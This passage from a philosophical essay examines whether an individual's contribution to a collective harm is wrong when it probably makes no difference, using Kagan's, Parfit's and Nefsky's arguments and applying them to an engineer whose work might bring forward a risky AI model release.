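Parfit's answer was that imperceptible harms are still harms. Kagan accepts that this may be true of some harms but finds it hard to believe about pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He changes Parfit's Harmless Torturers so that there is one victim and a machine with 1,000 switches, each under the control of a different person. With every switch off the victim feels no pain, and with every switch on he is in agony, but supposedly he can never feel the difference that one switch makes. Kagan argues that such a machine is impossible:

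1. At switch 0, when none are on, we ask the victim whether he is in pain, and he says "no".
2. If two neighbouring states feel the same to him, he gives the same answer in both.
3. If every state feels the same as the one before it, he must also say "no" with one switch on, with two, and so on up to 1,000.
4. But at switch 1,000 he says "yes".

The last two statements contradict each other, so at least one state must feel different from the one before it.

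Kagan thinks the difference may be tiny. The victim might begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10, rather than go straight from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". He might also miss the difference if he compares two neighbouring states directly. Having 66 switches on may seem to feel the same to him as having 67 on, even if 66 feels just like no current at all and 67 does not. Kagan thinks this explains why people believe in imperceptible-difference cases.

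If Kagan is right, all collective harms of this kind are triggering cases, and the earlier calculation applies to them. The 1,000 switches together add all of the pain, so the average switch adds a thousandth of it. A torturer who doesn't know how many other switches will be on should expect to add about that much.

The argument relies on a close link between what the victim reports and what he feels, which Nefsky disputes. In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without relying on reports. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one on each step. The flask on the first step contains one drop of water, the flask on the second contains two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Just before they drink, the traveller on the bottom step suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step. If one drop can never affect anyone's suffering, this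 helps her a great deal and does the others no harm, so total suffering must fall. But each step still has one traveller and the same flask. If the travellers are all alike, the total can't have changed, so the lost drop must matter to at least some of them.

Hedden also concludes that at least one switch must change how bad the pain is, but his reasons are closer to Parfit's. He holds that comparisons between pains are transitive and that a pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Unlike Kagan, he thinks a series could get worse overall without any step being a change for the worse, because two outcomes can be so hard to compare that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good.

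These difficulties about pain don't arise for release dates. If a model comes out earlier with 1,000 improvements than with none, then at some point between 0 and 1,000, adding one more improvement must change the date.

### When the buyer knows the numbers

Kagan's calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know whether their purchase will trigger an order, and he makes an exception for a buyer who knows that it won't. Suppose you have proof that your butcher orders a crate each time sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Your purchase would be the 67th, so you know that it will make no difference to any chicken. The expected harm is zero and you will enjoy the meal, so a consequentialist has no objection unless your purchase has other effects, such as encouraging others to eat chicken.

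Kagan admits that some people will find this disappointing, but he thinks consequentialists should accept it. The same call could also count against buying. If the organisation told you that 74 other people were going to buy, you would know that your purchase would condemn 25 more chickens.

The exception has an awkward consequence if all 67 buyers get the call. Each learns, correctly, that 66 others will buy whatever she does, so each may buy too. Together they cause the butcher to order 50 chickens, though he would have ordered none if they had all stayed at home. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post about Kagan's paper, discusses related problems in which everyone acts rightly and the result is still bad. The post treats these as a reason to expect less of moral theories, not as an objection to consequentialism. But the buyers' case means that Kagan's reply to the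 inefficacy problem works best when people don't know much about what the others are doing.

### What the engineer could know

To use this exception, the engineer would have to know roughly how many improvements her colleagues will make and where the thresholds are. She can't easily find out the number, even at her own company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which OpenAI's staff can see only the projects they have clearance for. While the company was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. An engineer under such rules doesn't see all the work at her own company, and she knows even less about its competitors.

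Thresholds are no easier to find, because release dates depend on more than technical progress. Sun (2025), citing *The Verge*, wrote in December that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later that month to 9 December because of competition from Google. Kahn reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) that when the model came out on 11 December, an OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, told reporters it was not a direct result of the "code red" declared by the company's chief executive. Both accounts could be true, since a company can bring forward a model it was already building. Even an engineer who had counted every improvement to that model would not have known when it would come out.

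Sometimes she might know that her work can't affect a particular release, because the model is finished and her code will go only into the next one, or because everyone is waiting for a new data centre. She is then like a customer who sees a green light. But her code will probably stay in use, so she would need to know the same about later models. Hedden makes this point about farming, where a fall in sales that changes nothing this year may still affect how much farmers invest in later years.

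She might also think her own improvement is too minor to matter. That is a reasonable guess about most improvements, but it may be hard to tell at the time whether it is right. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing power, from about 8 times in one comparison to 29 times in another. Someone who had tried the transformer only on very small models would have underestimated it.

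Hedden thinks that learning more about the thresholds and other people's behaviour will usually lower an act's expected effect, because in most cases no threshold will turn out to be near. In the rare case where one is near, the expected effect goes up. Knowing only that the system has some slack is of little help, because you would also need to know how much slack there is and how much other people have already used.

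The engineer may well have some evidence, but weaker evidence than the telephone call. Suppose it lowers her chance of being pivotal from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. The expected effect of her improvement then falls from 14 hours to about nine minutes. Kagan's exception still doesn't cover her, because it applies only to people who know that the expected harm of their act is zero.

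## Objections to the expected-value reply

Kagan's reply depends on his claims that every collective harm has a threshold, and that a person who doesn't know where it is should expect her own act to do about as much harm as the average act of its kind. Nefsky mainly attacks the claim about thresholds, and Budolfson attacks the claim about averages. Either objection could give the engineer a defence even if she doesn't know exactly what her 4,999 colleagues will do.

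### Harm without a trigger

In the fishing village case, Kagan assumes that the stock collapses once the villagers have caught some particular number of extra fish. Nefsky replies in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no such number (quoted in Chappell's 2013 blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*). If no sharp boundary separates a stock that can replenish itself from one that can't, the villagers may ruin the stock together even though no single fish makes the difference.

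This has the same form as the sorites paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one. It follows that no amount of sand is a heap, which is absurd. Most philosophers attribute the paradox to vagueness, since nothing fixes exactly how many grains a heap must have.

Kagan argues that at least one switch on the torture machine must change how the victim feels, because the switches together take the victim from no pain to agony. Nefsky objects that this dismisses the paradox without solving it. Similar reasoning would imply that a single hair separates the bald from the rest, because a full head of hair differs from a bald one. If what matters morally is vague in this way, the two ends of a series can differ morally even though no single step makes a morally relevant difference.

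Every switch changes the current, but a small change in something that causes harm need not make the harm any worse. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, imagines that one more ordinary act raises the sea by a trillionth of a metre, which may not add to the flooding.

Nefsky's other example is a voltmeter that registers only whole kilovolts and has a margin of error. Someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the total is close to a kilovolt, the display could change at any moment, and when it does, the explanation is probably some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings. Nefsky thinks we can't say that the display would have stayed at zero without the last tiny increase. All the increases together explain the reading, because without them the voltage would never have come close to a kilovolt. She thinks the torturers' switches may work the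 same way.

### Unknown thresholds and missing ones

Chappell answers that vagueness belongs to our descriptions and not to the things that matter. "Healthy" is a vague description of a fish stock, but he thinks the stock's actual tendency to replenish itself is not vague. That tendency weakens by degrees as the villagers catch more fish. Similarly, it may be vague whether a faint sensation counts as painful, but what matters is how much it hurts.

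Hedden also separates *whether* a state is painful from *how* painful it is. He says it is much less tempting to believe that each state is exactly as painful as the one before it than to believe that one grain never makes a heap, though he doesn't claim to solve the sorites paradox. Two neighbouring states might be *almost* equally painful, and a thousand such differences can add up to agony.

In the voltmeter case, Chappell argues that Nefsky confuses the last increase with the one that was needed. Suppose someone has made 1,000 increases when a vibration changes the display, and that with this vibration 990 would have been enough. The last increase was unnecessary, but 990 were still needed. Chappell concludes that some earlier increase was responsible. That isn't quite right by Kagan's test, because removing any one of the 1,000 would have left 999, which is still enough. But Kagan's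 argument requires only a chance that an increase is pivotal, and Nye makes this point more carefully in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* Even if the last increase probably made no difference, that doesn't mean it couldn't have made one.

In a later post, *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell in effect accuses his opponents of assuming that a threshold doesn't exist because its location is unknown. A referee had told him that overfishing has no definite tipping point because the outcome depends partly on luck. Chappell replies that a tipping point can exist even if luck makes it impossible to predict. Two other fallacies on his list are easy to commit when thinking about AI. One is to say that small changes don't affect a company's schedule while admitting that large ones do, even though enough small changes make a large one. The other is to generalise from the first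 act in a series, for example by concluding that the fiftieth improvement must do nothing because the first did nothing.

Chappell's assumption that nothing of basic moral importance can be vague is open to doubt. A commenter on his 2013 post suggested fairness as a counterexample. If two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, it seems fair for one to get a single drop more, and it is vague how much more would make the division unfair. Chappell conceded that this case was more compelling, though he thought fairness might also come in degrees. Philosophers still disagree about the wider argument. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for Nefsky's reasons, while Chappell calls the opposing view incoherent.

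Vagueness helps the engineer less than it helps the torturers. It may be vague whether a company has tested a model "enough", but the chance that the model does something catastrophic can still rise as the testing gets shorter. The engineer could say, as Nefsky does about the sea, that releasing a model a few hours earlier doesn't change anything people care about. That is probably true of most releases, but to say it of every release, she would have to believe that a few more hours of testing could never reveal a serious fault.

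### Ms Lavish and Ms Green

Nefsky's later paper presents a dilemma that arises even if there is always some chance of making a difference. Her example is Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives a large SUV along a scenic road on Sundays for fun. Surely Ms Lavish shouldn't live like this, given what we know about the climate. Expected value explains this only if the expected harm of each drive outweighs her enjoyment.

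Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that crossing a threshold may make no difference, because if Lavish stayed at home instead of driving, the rest of the world would push emissions past the same threshold an imperceptible moment later. The philosopher John Broome replies that in a chaotic atmosphere even a tiny change of timing could redirect a storm. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to redirect the storm away from a town as towards one, so these chances cancel out. She allows one exception. If global emissions happen to peak exactly at a threshold, nobody else will cross it later, and each drive will have made a difference. This is very unlikely, and the expected harm might be too small to count against a pleasant drive.

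Suppose, however, that the expected harm is large enough to make one of Lavish's Sunday drives wrong. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, has no air conditioning and rarely uses her old car except to drive to the woods for an occasional hike. If one of these drives produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, the two have the same expected value, so Green's is wrong too. Nefsky finds this implausibly strict. Many people would say that Green may take her trip because she already does so much, but how she lives otherwise doesn't change what the drive will cause.

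The strict half of the dilemma is more troubling when the possible harm is human extinction. If eight billion people would die, a one in a billion chance of tipping the outcome amounts to eight expected deaths. If that makes the engineer's work wrong, it might also be wrong to pay for a chatbot subscription or repair the air conditioning at an AI company. A defender of expected value can point out that people who do these things probably cause far less expected harm than she does. But the expected harm she does is so large that even a much smaller amount may outweigh the value of a subscription.

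In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) think the literature contains good answers to both halves. They also endorse Asker's argument that Nefsky's account, on which an act can help without making a difference, faces a similar dilemma. In their view, any plausible account has to make the strength of a reason to contribute proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. Otherwise it can't explain why someone should spend an evening organising a union instead of arguing with hostile strangers online.

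Nefsky had previously raised a related worry about the torturers. If there is only one victim, each torturer adds a fraction of a barely perceptible pain, which a nice massage in return might outweigh. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell replies that a tiny pain lasting decades could be a serious harm. If the pain is brief and the torturers gain more in total than the victim loses, the question is whether many small benefits can justify one person's agony, which is a familiar difficulty for consequentialists but unrelated to whether individuals make a difference.

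### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson is willing to grant that every collective harm has a threshold, but argues that buffers can still make the chance of crossing one much smaller than Kagan supposes. A buffer is slack in a system that absorbs small changes in what individuals do, so those changes rarely affect the outcome.

In Budolfson's main example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them for heat. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that a customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, which is one shirt in expectation. But someone who knows how Richard runs his business knows there is almost no chance of exactly 18,001 sales, so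 the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks the mistake is to assume that if *n* acts together have some effect, and you don't know how many people will act, your own act has 1/*n* of that effect in expectation. You usually have other evidence. Your chance of being pivotal depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the expected total is from the threshold. Even a small gap can make that chance low if the gap is reliable. The same is true of an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a voter in New Jersey, where a forecast puts the better candidate's share of the vote between 56 and 64 percent.

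He finds similar slack in the meat trade. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Ranchers often raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get, so even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, it would hardly affect the size of the herd.

He also argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce. This example is less convincing, because a grid has to match generation to total demand, which is the sum of what all homes and businesses use, and a change too small for anyone to measure may still be part of that sum.

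Budolfson points out that buffers have an odd moral consequence if only an act's effects can make it wrong. Factory farmers could make it acceptable to buy their chickens by treating chickens worse, producing and wasting so many more that no single purchase could possibly matter. An AI company could similarly make it acceptable to work there by hiring more engineers than it needs.

### Fifty improvements, with ten to spare

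When the engineer had no idea how many improvements there would be, she had a 1 in 50 chance of bringing a release forward by 30 days, or 0.6 days in expectation. Now suppose that the release needs 50 improvements and will come 30 days later if there are fewer. Past releases tell her that the total, counting her own improvement, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2.5. About two-thirds of the time, the total will be within 2.5 of the mean. Her improvement is pivotal only if the total is exactly 50, which is four standard deviations below the mean:

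chance of exactly 50 ≈ [1 ÷ (2.5 × √(2π))] × e^(−(50 − 60)² ÷ (2 × 2.5²)) ≈ 0.16 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.00005

expected effect ≈ 0.00005 × 30 days ≈ 2 minutes

Sixty improvements bring the release forward by 30 days, an average of half a day each. That is far more than the expected effect of a single improvement, so Budolfson is right that an act's expected effect can be a tiny fraction of the average.

The answer depends heavily on how well she knows the mean, however. Suppose that 60 is only her best estimate, and that her uncertainty about the true mean also follows a normal distribution. The two sources of uncertainty then combine and make the bell curve wider:

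| Standard deviation of her estimate of the mean | Chance that her improvement is pivotal | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she knows the mean) | 0.00005 | 2 minutes |
| 2.5 | 0.002 | 1.5 hours |
| 5 | 0.014 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 0.024 | 17 hours |

If she could easily be wrong by five improvements, the expected effect is about 70 percent of the original 0.6 days. If she could easily be wrong by ten, it is larger than when she knew nothing, because she now has some reason to think the total will be fairly near 50.

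A bigger buffer would lower her chance of being pivotal by less than the formula implies. With a known mean of 70, the formula gives a chance of about two in a million billion, but nobody should be that confident about a software schedule. Suppose she allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that her figures are worthless, and that if they are, her chance of being pivotal goes back to 1 in 50. Her overall chance is then at least 1 in 50,000, however large the buffer appears to be.

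### How much people know about the slack

The dispute between Budolfson and his critics is therefore largely about evidence. Chappell argues that buffers protect a consumer only if other people behave predictably. Someone considering giving up meat on moral grounds has some reason to suspect that others are too, so she shouldn't be sure that the threshold will remain far away. Engineers considering resignation could reason the same way about their colleagues.

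Hedden argues that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than abolishing them, which can make the effect of crossing one correspondingly larger. In the T-shirt case, Budolfson stipulates where the threshold is and how many shirts Richard sells. Hedden thinks not even industry experts know the equivalent facts about chickens, especially over the long run. Voters are better informed, since they have opinion polls and know the rule for winning.

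Hedden concedes in a footnote that even if you know neither the threshold nor the total, you might know that the two are likely to be far apart, because someone has arranged things that way. Richard, for example, may have designed his business so that sales never come near the point at which he would have to print more. Hedden doubts that this is true of farming, where many independent producers respond to a market that none of them controls. But a single AI company plans its releases and decides how many engineers to hire, and a cautious manager will hire enough to leave a margin. This makes Budolfson's objection stronger for the engineer than for someone buying a chicken, at least within one company, though no single planner controls the race between companies.

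*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* offers a different argument, which could work even for a voter in a safe state. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it would cause that outcome. If other people think much as you do, your decision to vote is evidence that they will vote too. Even a weak correlation can be enough. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people each get $1 million if both stay loyal, but only $1,000 if both betray each other. Each gets $1,000 more by betraying, whatever the other does. Evidential decision theory still recommends loyalty if the chance that they will choose alike is more than 50.05 percent.

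If the engineer's colleagues resemble her, her resignation would be evidence that some of them will resign too, and many resignations could use up the slack. Most philosophers in this debate assume the rival causal theory, which counts only what her resignation would cause. They would say that by resigning she would learn about her colleagues but not influence them.

### Cases that expected value can't settle

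Hedden defends Kagan's verdicts but rejects both of his general claims. In one of Hedden's counterexamples, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven for eternity, but if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One person's flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so it has zero chance of making the outcome worse, and expected value gives that person no reason to leave the switch alone.

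This has no bearing on extinction, because it involves infinitely many people acting, and AI companies employ a finite number. The deaths of eight billion people would be an enormous but finite loss, so we can still multiply it by a probability. Someone who thinks extinction would be infinitely bad has a different problem, because any chance of it above zero would then have infinite expected harm, and buying a chatbot subscription would be as bad in expectation as founding an AI company.

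Hedden's other counterexample is a series of outcomes that gets worse overall although no single step makes it worse, because neighboring outcomes are hard to compare, or "on a par". Two very different careers can be on a par, so that a slightly higher salary in one doesn't make it the better choice. Some effects of AI might fit this pattern, if releasing a model a day earlier brings slightly more medical benefit and slightly more danger. Hedden argues that a plausible theory of how to choose between outcomes on a par would still condemn most of the acts we want to condemn. He concludes that consequentialism generally requires people to do their part, although Kagan's argument for this is too simple.

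### When a tiny chance is enough

In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham (2020) show why the expected-value argument can't give the same verdict in every case. They imagine a chocolate mousse whose special flavour comes from torturing puppies, with one puppy tortured for every ten orders. A customer has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the torture, so expected value counts against ordering only if the harm to the puppy is more than ten times the extra pleasure she gets from the mousse over a vegan chocolate bar. With a chance of 0.00005, the harm would have to be more than 20,000 times the benefit, which might be true of a catastrophe but not of a ruined afternoon.

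To defend the expected-value approach, Nye imagines an election in which one candidate's climate policy would save at least 326 million lives. A voter in Wyoming has only about a 1 in 30 billion chance of deciding the result, but a vote for that candidate still saves roughly 0.011 lives in expectation, or 317 days of one person's life, which far outweighs the trouble of voting. Nye also thinks the approach sensibly rules out speeding through a residential area because you are late for work, but allows speeding to get a dying person to hospital.

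Nye also answers the philosopher Bernward Gesang, who argues that it may be impossible for one person's emissions to matter, not just unlikely. Nye thinks Gesang shows at most that the effects are partly random and have no precise probability. Other philosophers have extended expected-value reasoning to imprecise probabilities, and Nye uses their work to answer Nefsky's point about vagueness too. A simple case might go like this. Suppose "too little testing" could reasonably mean anything from less than 90 days to less than 100. Wherever you draw the line, shortening the tests has some chance of crossing it. If the expected harm outweighs the benefit on every reasonable way of drawing the line, it doesn't matter that none is uniquely correct.

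The same arithmetic limits what the engineer can gain from a buffer. Suppose that releasing a powerful model 30 days earlier raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), which amounts to 800,000 deaths in expectation. If her improvement has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the earlier release, it causes 16,000 deaths in expectation. With the buffer, it still causes about 43. But if the earlier release makes extinction no more likely, her improvement causes no deaths in expectation, with or without the buffer. If the earlier release makes extinction less likely, she should want her improvement to cause it.

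Chappell notices that people who argue against voting often confuse two doubts. They claim that one vote makes no difference and, when challenged, say instead that nobody can tell which candidate is better. An engineer who isn't sure whether her company makes the AI race safer has a real doubt, but it would be just as serious if she knew her work was decisive.

### Where AI development has slack

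A fixed launch date is the most obvious buffer in AI development. If a company has promised to release a model on 1 June and the engineers finish on 20 May, one more improvement won't get it out any sooner. But companies sometimes move their dates, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.2. Even when the date is fixed, extra work can make the model more capable, so an engineer may affect what the company releases rather than when.

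A buffer absorbs a change by letting something else vary, and that other thing may matter too. Budolfson mentions that ranchers cope with bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less, which keeps the herd the same size but leaves the cattle worse off. An AI company that is short of engineers might keep its launch date by spending less time on safety testing. The engineer's resignation would then make the release more dangerous without delaying it.

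Chip deliveries create another kind of slack. If a company can't start training until new chips arrive in September, code finished in July will be used no sooner than code finished in August. An additional researcher may also add little if everyone is already queuing for computing time. But when chips are scarce, work that gets more out of each chip becomes more valuable, because it has much the same effect as a larger delivery.

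Other work has a more continuous effect. If training takes 90 days and an engineer makes the code 1 percent faster, the run finishes almost 22 hours sooner, whatever her colleagues do. Fixing faults that interrupt training also shortens the run. The time she saves may still not lead to an earlier release, for example if the finished model has to wait for a launch date.

Improvements can also carry over from one model to the next. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's paper shirts fall apart after a month, so leftover stock never reduces the next print run. Code lasts longer than that. If ten of the 60 improvements are surplus and the next model can use them, it needs only 40 new ones rather than 50, and after five releases the surplus would supply a whole model. To the extent that this happens, the buffer only delays the effect of the engineer's work, and her expected effect moves back towards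 the average. Work that is useful for only one model, such as adjusting settings that the next design will discard, is more like the paper shirts.

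## Overdetermination, pre-emption and replacement

A buffer makes it unlikely that the engineer's work affects the outcome, but even a small chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill billions of people can be a strong reason against the work. This reasoning fails if she knows that the outcome doesn't depend on her. Suppose the race will end in catastrophe if at least 4,000 of the 5,000 staff keep working, and she knows that the other 4,999 will all stay. Her chance of making a difference is zero, so her work adds nothing to the expected number of deaths. Kagan accepts that his argument doesn't count against her work in such a case.

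Nobody knows this much about 4,999 colleagues. But many people would say that she still acts wrongly, and if they are right, something other than the difference she makes must explain why. She may also be fairly sure that her employer would replace her if she left, even if she doesn't know where the thresholds are.

### Two bullets, either of them fatal

In one of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y makes the man worse off, because he would have died from the other's bullet anyway. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, then neither of them acts wrongly. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd, and counts the assumption behind it as the second of five mistakes he identifies in moral mathematics.

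Parfit appeals instead to what the two acts do as a set. X and Y together kill the man, because he would have lived if neither had fired, and so each of them acts wrongly. Parfit withdrew this claim about sets in 1988, but it is still the most direct answer to the engineer.

Parfit also applies it to pre-emption. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y shortens the man's life by a few minutes but spares him the pain, so on balance Y doesn't make things worse for him. X doesn't either, since Y would have killed him anyway. Parfit again says that both act wrongly because together they harm the man.

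Parfit then changes Y's motive. Y now kills the poisoned man only because this is an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else's life, and because Y knows the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y does what he ought to do. He thinks X is the real murderer, although Y does the killing, because Y would have left the man alone if X hadn't poisoned him.

The two poison stories differ in whether Y would have acted without X. A similar question arises when a company says its rivals would have built dangerous AI anyway. If they would have, the company is like the poisoner in the original story. If they joined the race only because this company started it, the company is like the poisoner in the revised story, and the harm depends on what it did.

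### Who belongs to the group?

Parfit needs to limit who counts as a member of the group. The man would also have survived the shooting if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. Parfit therefore counts only the *smallest* group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group is X and Y in the shooting, and X alone in the revised poison story.

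This works only if there is a single smallest group. In the engineer's case, the catastrophe needs 4,000 of the 5,000 people, so any 1,001 of them could prevent it by stopping work, and no smaller group could. The number of such groups is more than a thousand digits long, and nothing about the case singles out one of them as the group that does the harm. Taken literally, Parfit's definition implies that nobody belongs to the group, even though 5,000 people have caused a catastrophe.

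Parfit noticed the difficulty in a version of the mine rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Any two of the five form a smallest group, and he admits his definition needs some further claim. One repair is to count a person as a member if she belongs to at least one group that is just big enough, meaning it would no longer be big enough without her. Astaire still doesn't count, because X and Y are enough without him, but all 5,000 engineers do. Parfit says something similar about the wounded men in the desert. If one person too many has added a pint to the cart, everyone who contributed belongs to the group that helps the men, although the cart would still have been full if any one of them had not contributed.

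The repaired definition counts everyone equally as a member, however many more people take part than are needed. If 50,000 people were racing and 4,000 were enough, the engineer would be as much a member as before. This makes it harder to avoid Nefsky's question of why membership should make an act wrong.

### Knowing that enough others will act

Parfit thinks that what people know affects what they should do. If you believe a group of helpers is already large enough, you have no moral reason to join it, so you may keep your pint of water if you find the cart full.

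Parfit states this rule only for benefits. Under a matching rule for harm, you would have no moral reason to hold back if you believed enough other people were already doing the harm. This would excuse the engineer, but also each gunman who knows the other is about to fire. Parfit's rule for groups that cause suffering is nearly the opposite. Provided some further conditions hold, a person acts wrongly if she knows the facts and believes that enough others will act as she does. So the engineer's belief that the race will continue without her counts against her.

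One of the further conditions, however, is that the victims must suffer *most* if all the members act. In the engineer's case, they suffer just as much if 4,000 people work as if 5,000 do. If "most" means more than they would if anyone dropped out, the condition isn't met and the rule doesn't apply to her. It does apply if "most" only means that no other combination of acts would be worse. Parfit saw a similar problem with his torturers and said the rule needed a complicated qualification, but he didn't provide one.

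Treating helping and harming differently isn't arbitrary. The point of helping the wounded men is to get water to them, so the reason to help disappears once they have as much as the cart can carry. The reason not to shoot someone may remain even when somebody else is shooting him. But a philosopher who thinks that only results matter can't draw this distinction, because neither an extra pint nor an extra bullet would change the result.

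### Causing a harm without making a difference

Another way to connect the engineer with the catastrophe is to argue that she is one of its causes. Barry and Øverland discuss this idea in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* with a story about Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises and Robinson drowns. Suppose that 40 loads would have been enough. Then Robinson would have drowned even without the load from Tom, one of the 51.

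The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, on which Tom is nevertheless a cause. Under this test, something is a cause of a result if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that result. Tom's load and 39 others are enough to flood the island, but those 39 are not enough without his. The same is true of everyone else who shovelled. It is also true of the engineer, because her work and that of 3,999 colleagues would be sufficient, but the work of those 3,999 alone would not be.

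Barry and Øverland reject Wright's test because of cases like this one. Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a shop window. Bill's rock smashes it, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later without touching any glass. They argue that the test counts Ben as a cause, though he obviously didn't help to break the window. A defender of the test could reply that Ben's throw was sufficient only if the window was still intact when his rock arrived, and it wasn't. That seems right, but it means we can't tell who caused a harm just by counting the people who acted. If the work of the first 4,000 engineers had already made the catastrophe inevitable, the last 1,000 might be no more a cause of it than Ben was of the broken window.

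Barry and Øverland prefer to look at exactly how the harm came about. If people shovelled at different times, the first 40 drowned Robinson and the other 11 had no part in it. If they all shovelled at once, all 51 drowned him, and about 78 percent of each load was needed. Tom doesn't know beforehand whether he will be among those who drown Robinson. Barry and Øverland think the strength of his reason not to shovel depends on how likely he is to be among them and how bad the outcome would be. If the engineer is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, she has an 80 percent chance of being among the 4,000 who bring about the catastrophe, though she cannot affect whether it happens.

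This 80 percent may not matter morally. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), a reply to Barry and Øverland, objects that a group can act wrongly without every member doing so. Barry and Øverland could answer that Tom affects the details, perhaps by making Robinson drown a few minutes sooner. The reply accepts that a few minutes of life matter, but argues that one person is unlikely to affect anything comparable in a case as large as climate change. A drive in the desert might make a drought hotter by an infinitesimal fraction of a degree.

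The engineer's effect on timing could be more serious than that. If a year of her work made everyone on Earth die about an hour and three-quarters (a five-thousandth of a year) sooner, they would lose about 1.6 million years of life in total. In that case her work makes a difference, which we can count in the ordinary way. We still don't know whether it would be wrong for her to be one of the causes of a catastrophe that would have come at the same moment without her.

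Barry and Øverland have a better argument, about what other people may do to stop the harm. Suppose that a passer-by could save Robinson, but only by imposing a heavy burden on somebody. It seems he may impose a far heavier one on the 51 than on people who never went near the lake. If Tom had no more reason than a stranger to keep his waste out of the water, it is hard to see why he should have to bear a greater burden. Similarly, if stopping the race meant that 5,000 people had to lose their jobs, it would seem fairer for those people to be AI engineers than bakers. This gives some reason to think that causing a harm matters even when it makes no difference, though it doesn't show how much.

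A sceptic could still explain away the feeling that Tom acts wrongly. Barry and Øverland point out that shovelling waste into a lake usually does harm if it has any effect, and that we are rarely certain one more load makes no difference. When we try to imagine a case where it certainly makes none, we may still be condemning the ordinary case.

### A job that someone else will take

The engineer's colleagues do their work alongside her, but a replacement would start only if she left. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that the possibility of replacement is a problem for consequentialists even if Kagan is right about thresholds. His main example is George, a scientist who could take a job researching chemical weapons, which he thinks nobody should develop. If he turns the job down, another scientist will certainly take it and do equivalent research.

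Kagan's argument relies on the chance that you will be the one who crosses a threshold. George is *certain* to cross one if he accepts, because the research goes ahead only if someone takes the job. But someone else will take it if he declines, so the expected effect of his accepting is zero, however carefully we calculate it.

Venkatesh finds pre-emption in climate policy too. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a fixed number of permits to emit carbon. If you buy fewer carbon-intensive products, their makers need fewer permits, but other firms buy the spare permits and emit the carbon instead. He accepts that this offsetting is seldom complete. Some emissions don't require a permit, for example, so cutting your own emissions by a tonne probably still cuts the total by part of a tonne. This limits his argument, since George's refusal is certain to change nothing only because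 Venkatesh stipulates it. If the post had a 20 percent chance of staying empty when he refused, taking the job would have 20 percent of the expected effect it would have if nobody else wanted it.

Parfit's claim about sets doesn't help much with George. Both gunmen fire, but the other scientist never does any weapons research, so there is no second harmful act to group with George's. George might belong to a group with the rest of the laboratory's staff, but the laboratory could replace them too. On Wright's test, George's work is a cause of the weapons, because the work the other scientist would have done is not among the actual conditions. But George can say that the weapons would have been just as deadly without him, and the test doesn't show why he is wrong to find that reassuring.

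The story comes from Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), in which the case for taking the job is stronger. George has a family to support and trouble finding work. The man who would take the job instead has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. By accepting, George would help his family and might even slow the research. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would tell him to accept. Williams thought that a theory must be missing something if it makes this *obviously* the right answer.

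Williams's reply is about integrity, in the sense of living by one's own deepest commitments. George has built his life partly on his opposition to these weapons. Williams thinks it absurd to expect him to set that conviction aside whenever other people's plans make doing so the most useful option. This expectation would make George a channel between other people's projects and the best available result, and alienate him from his own actions.

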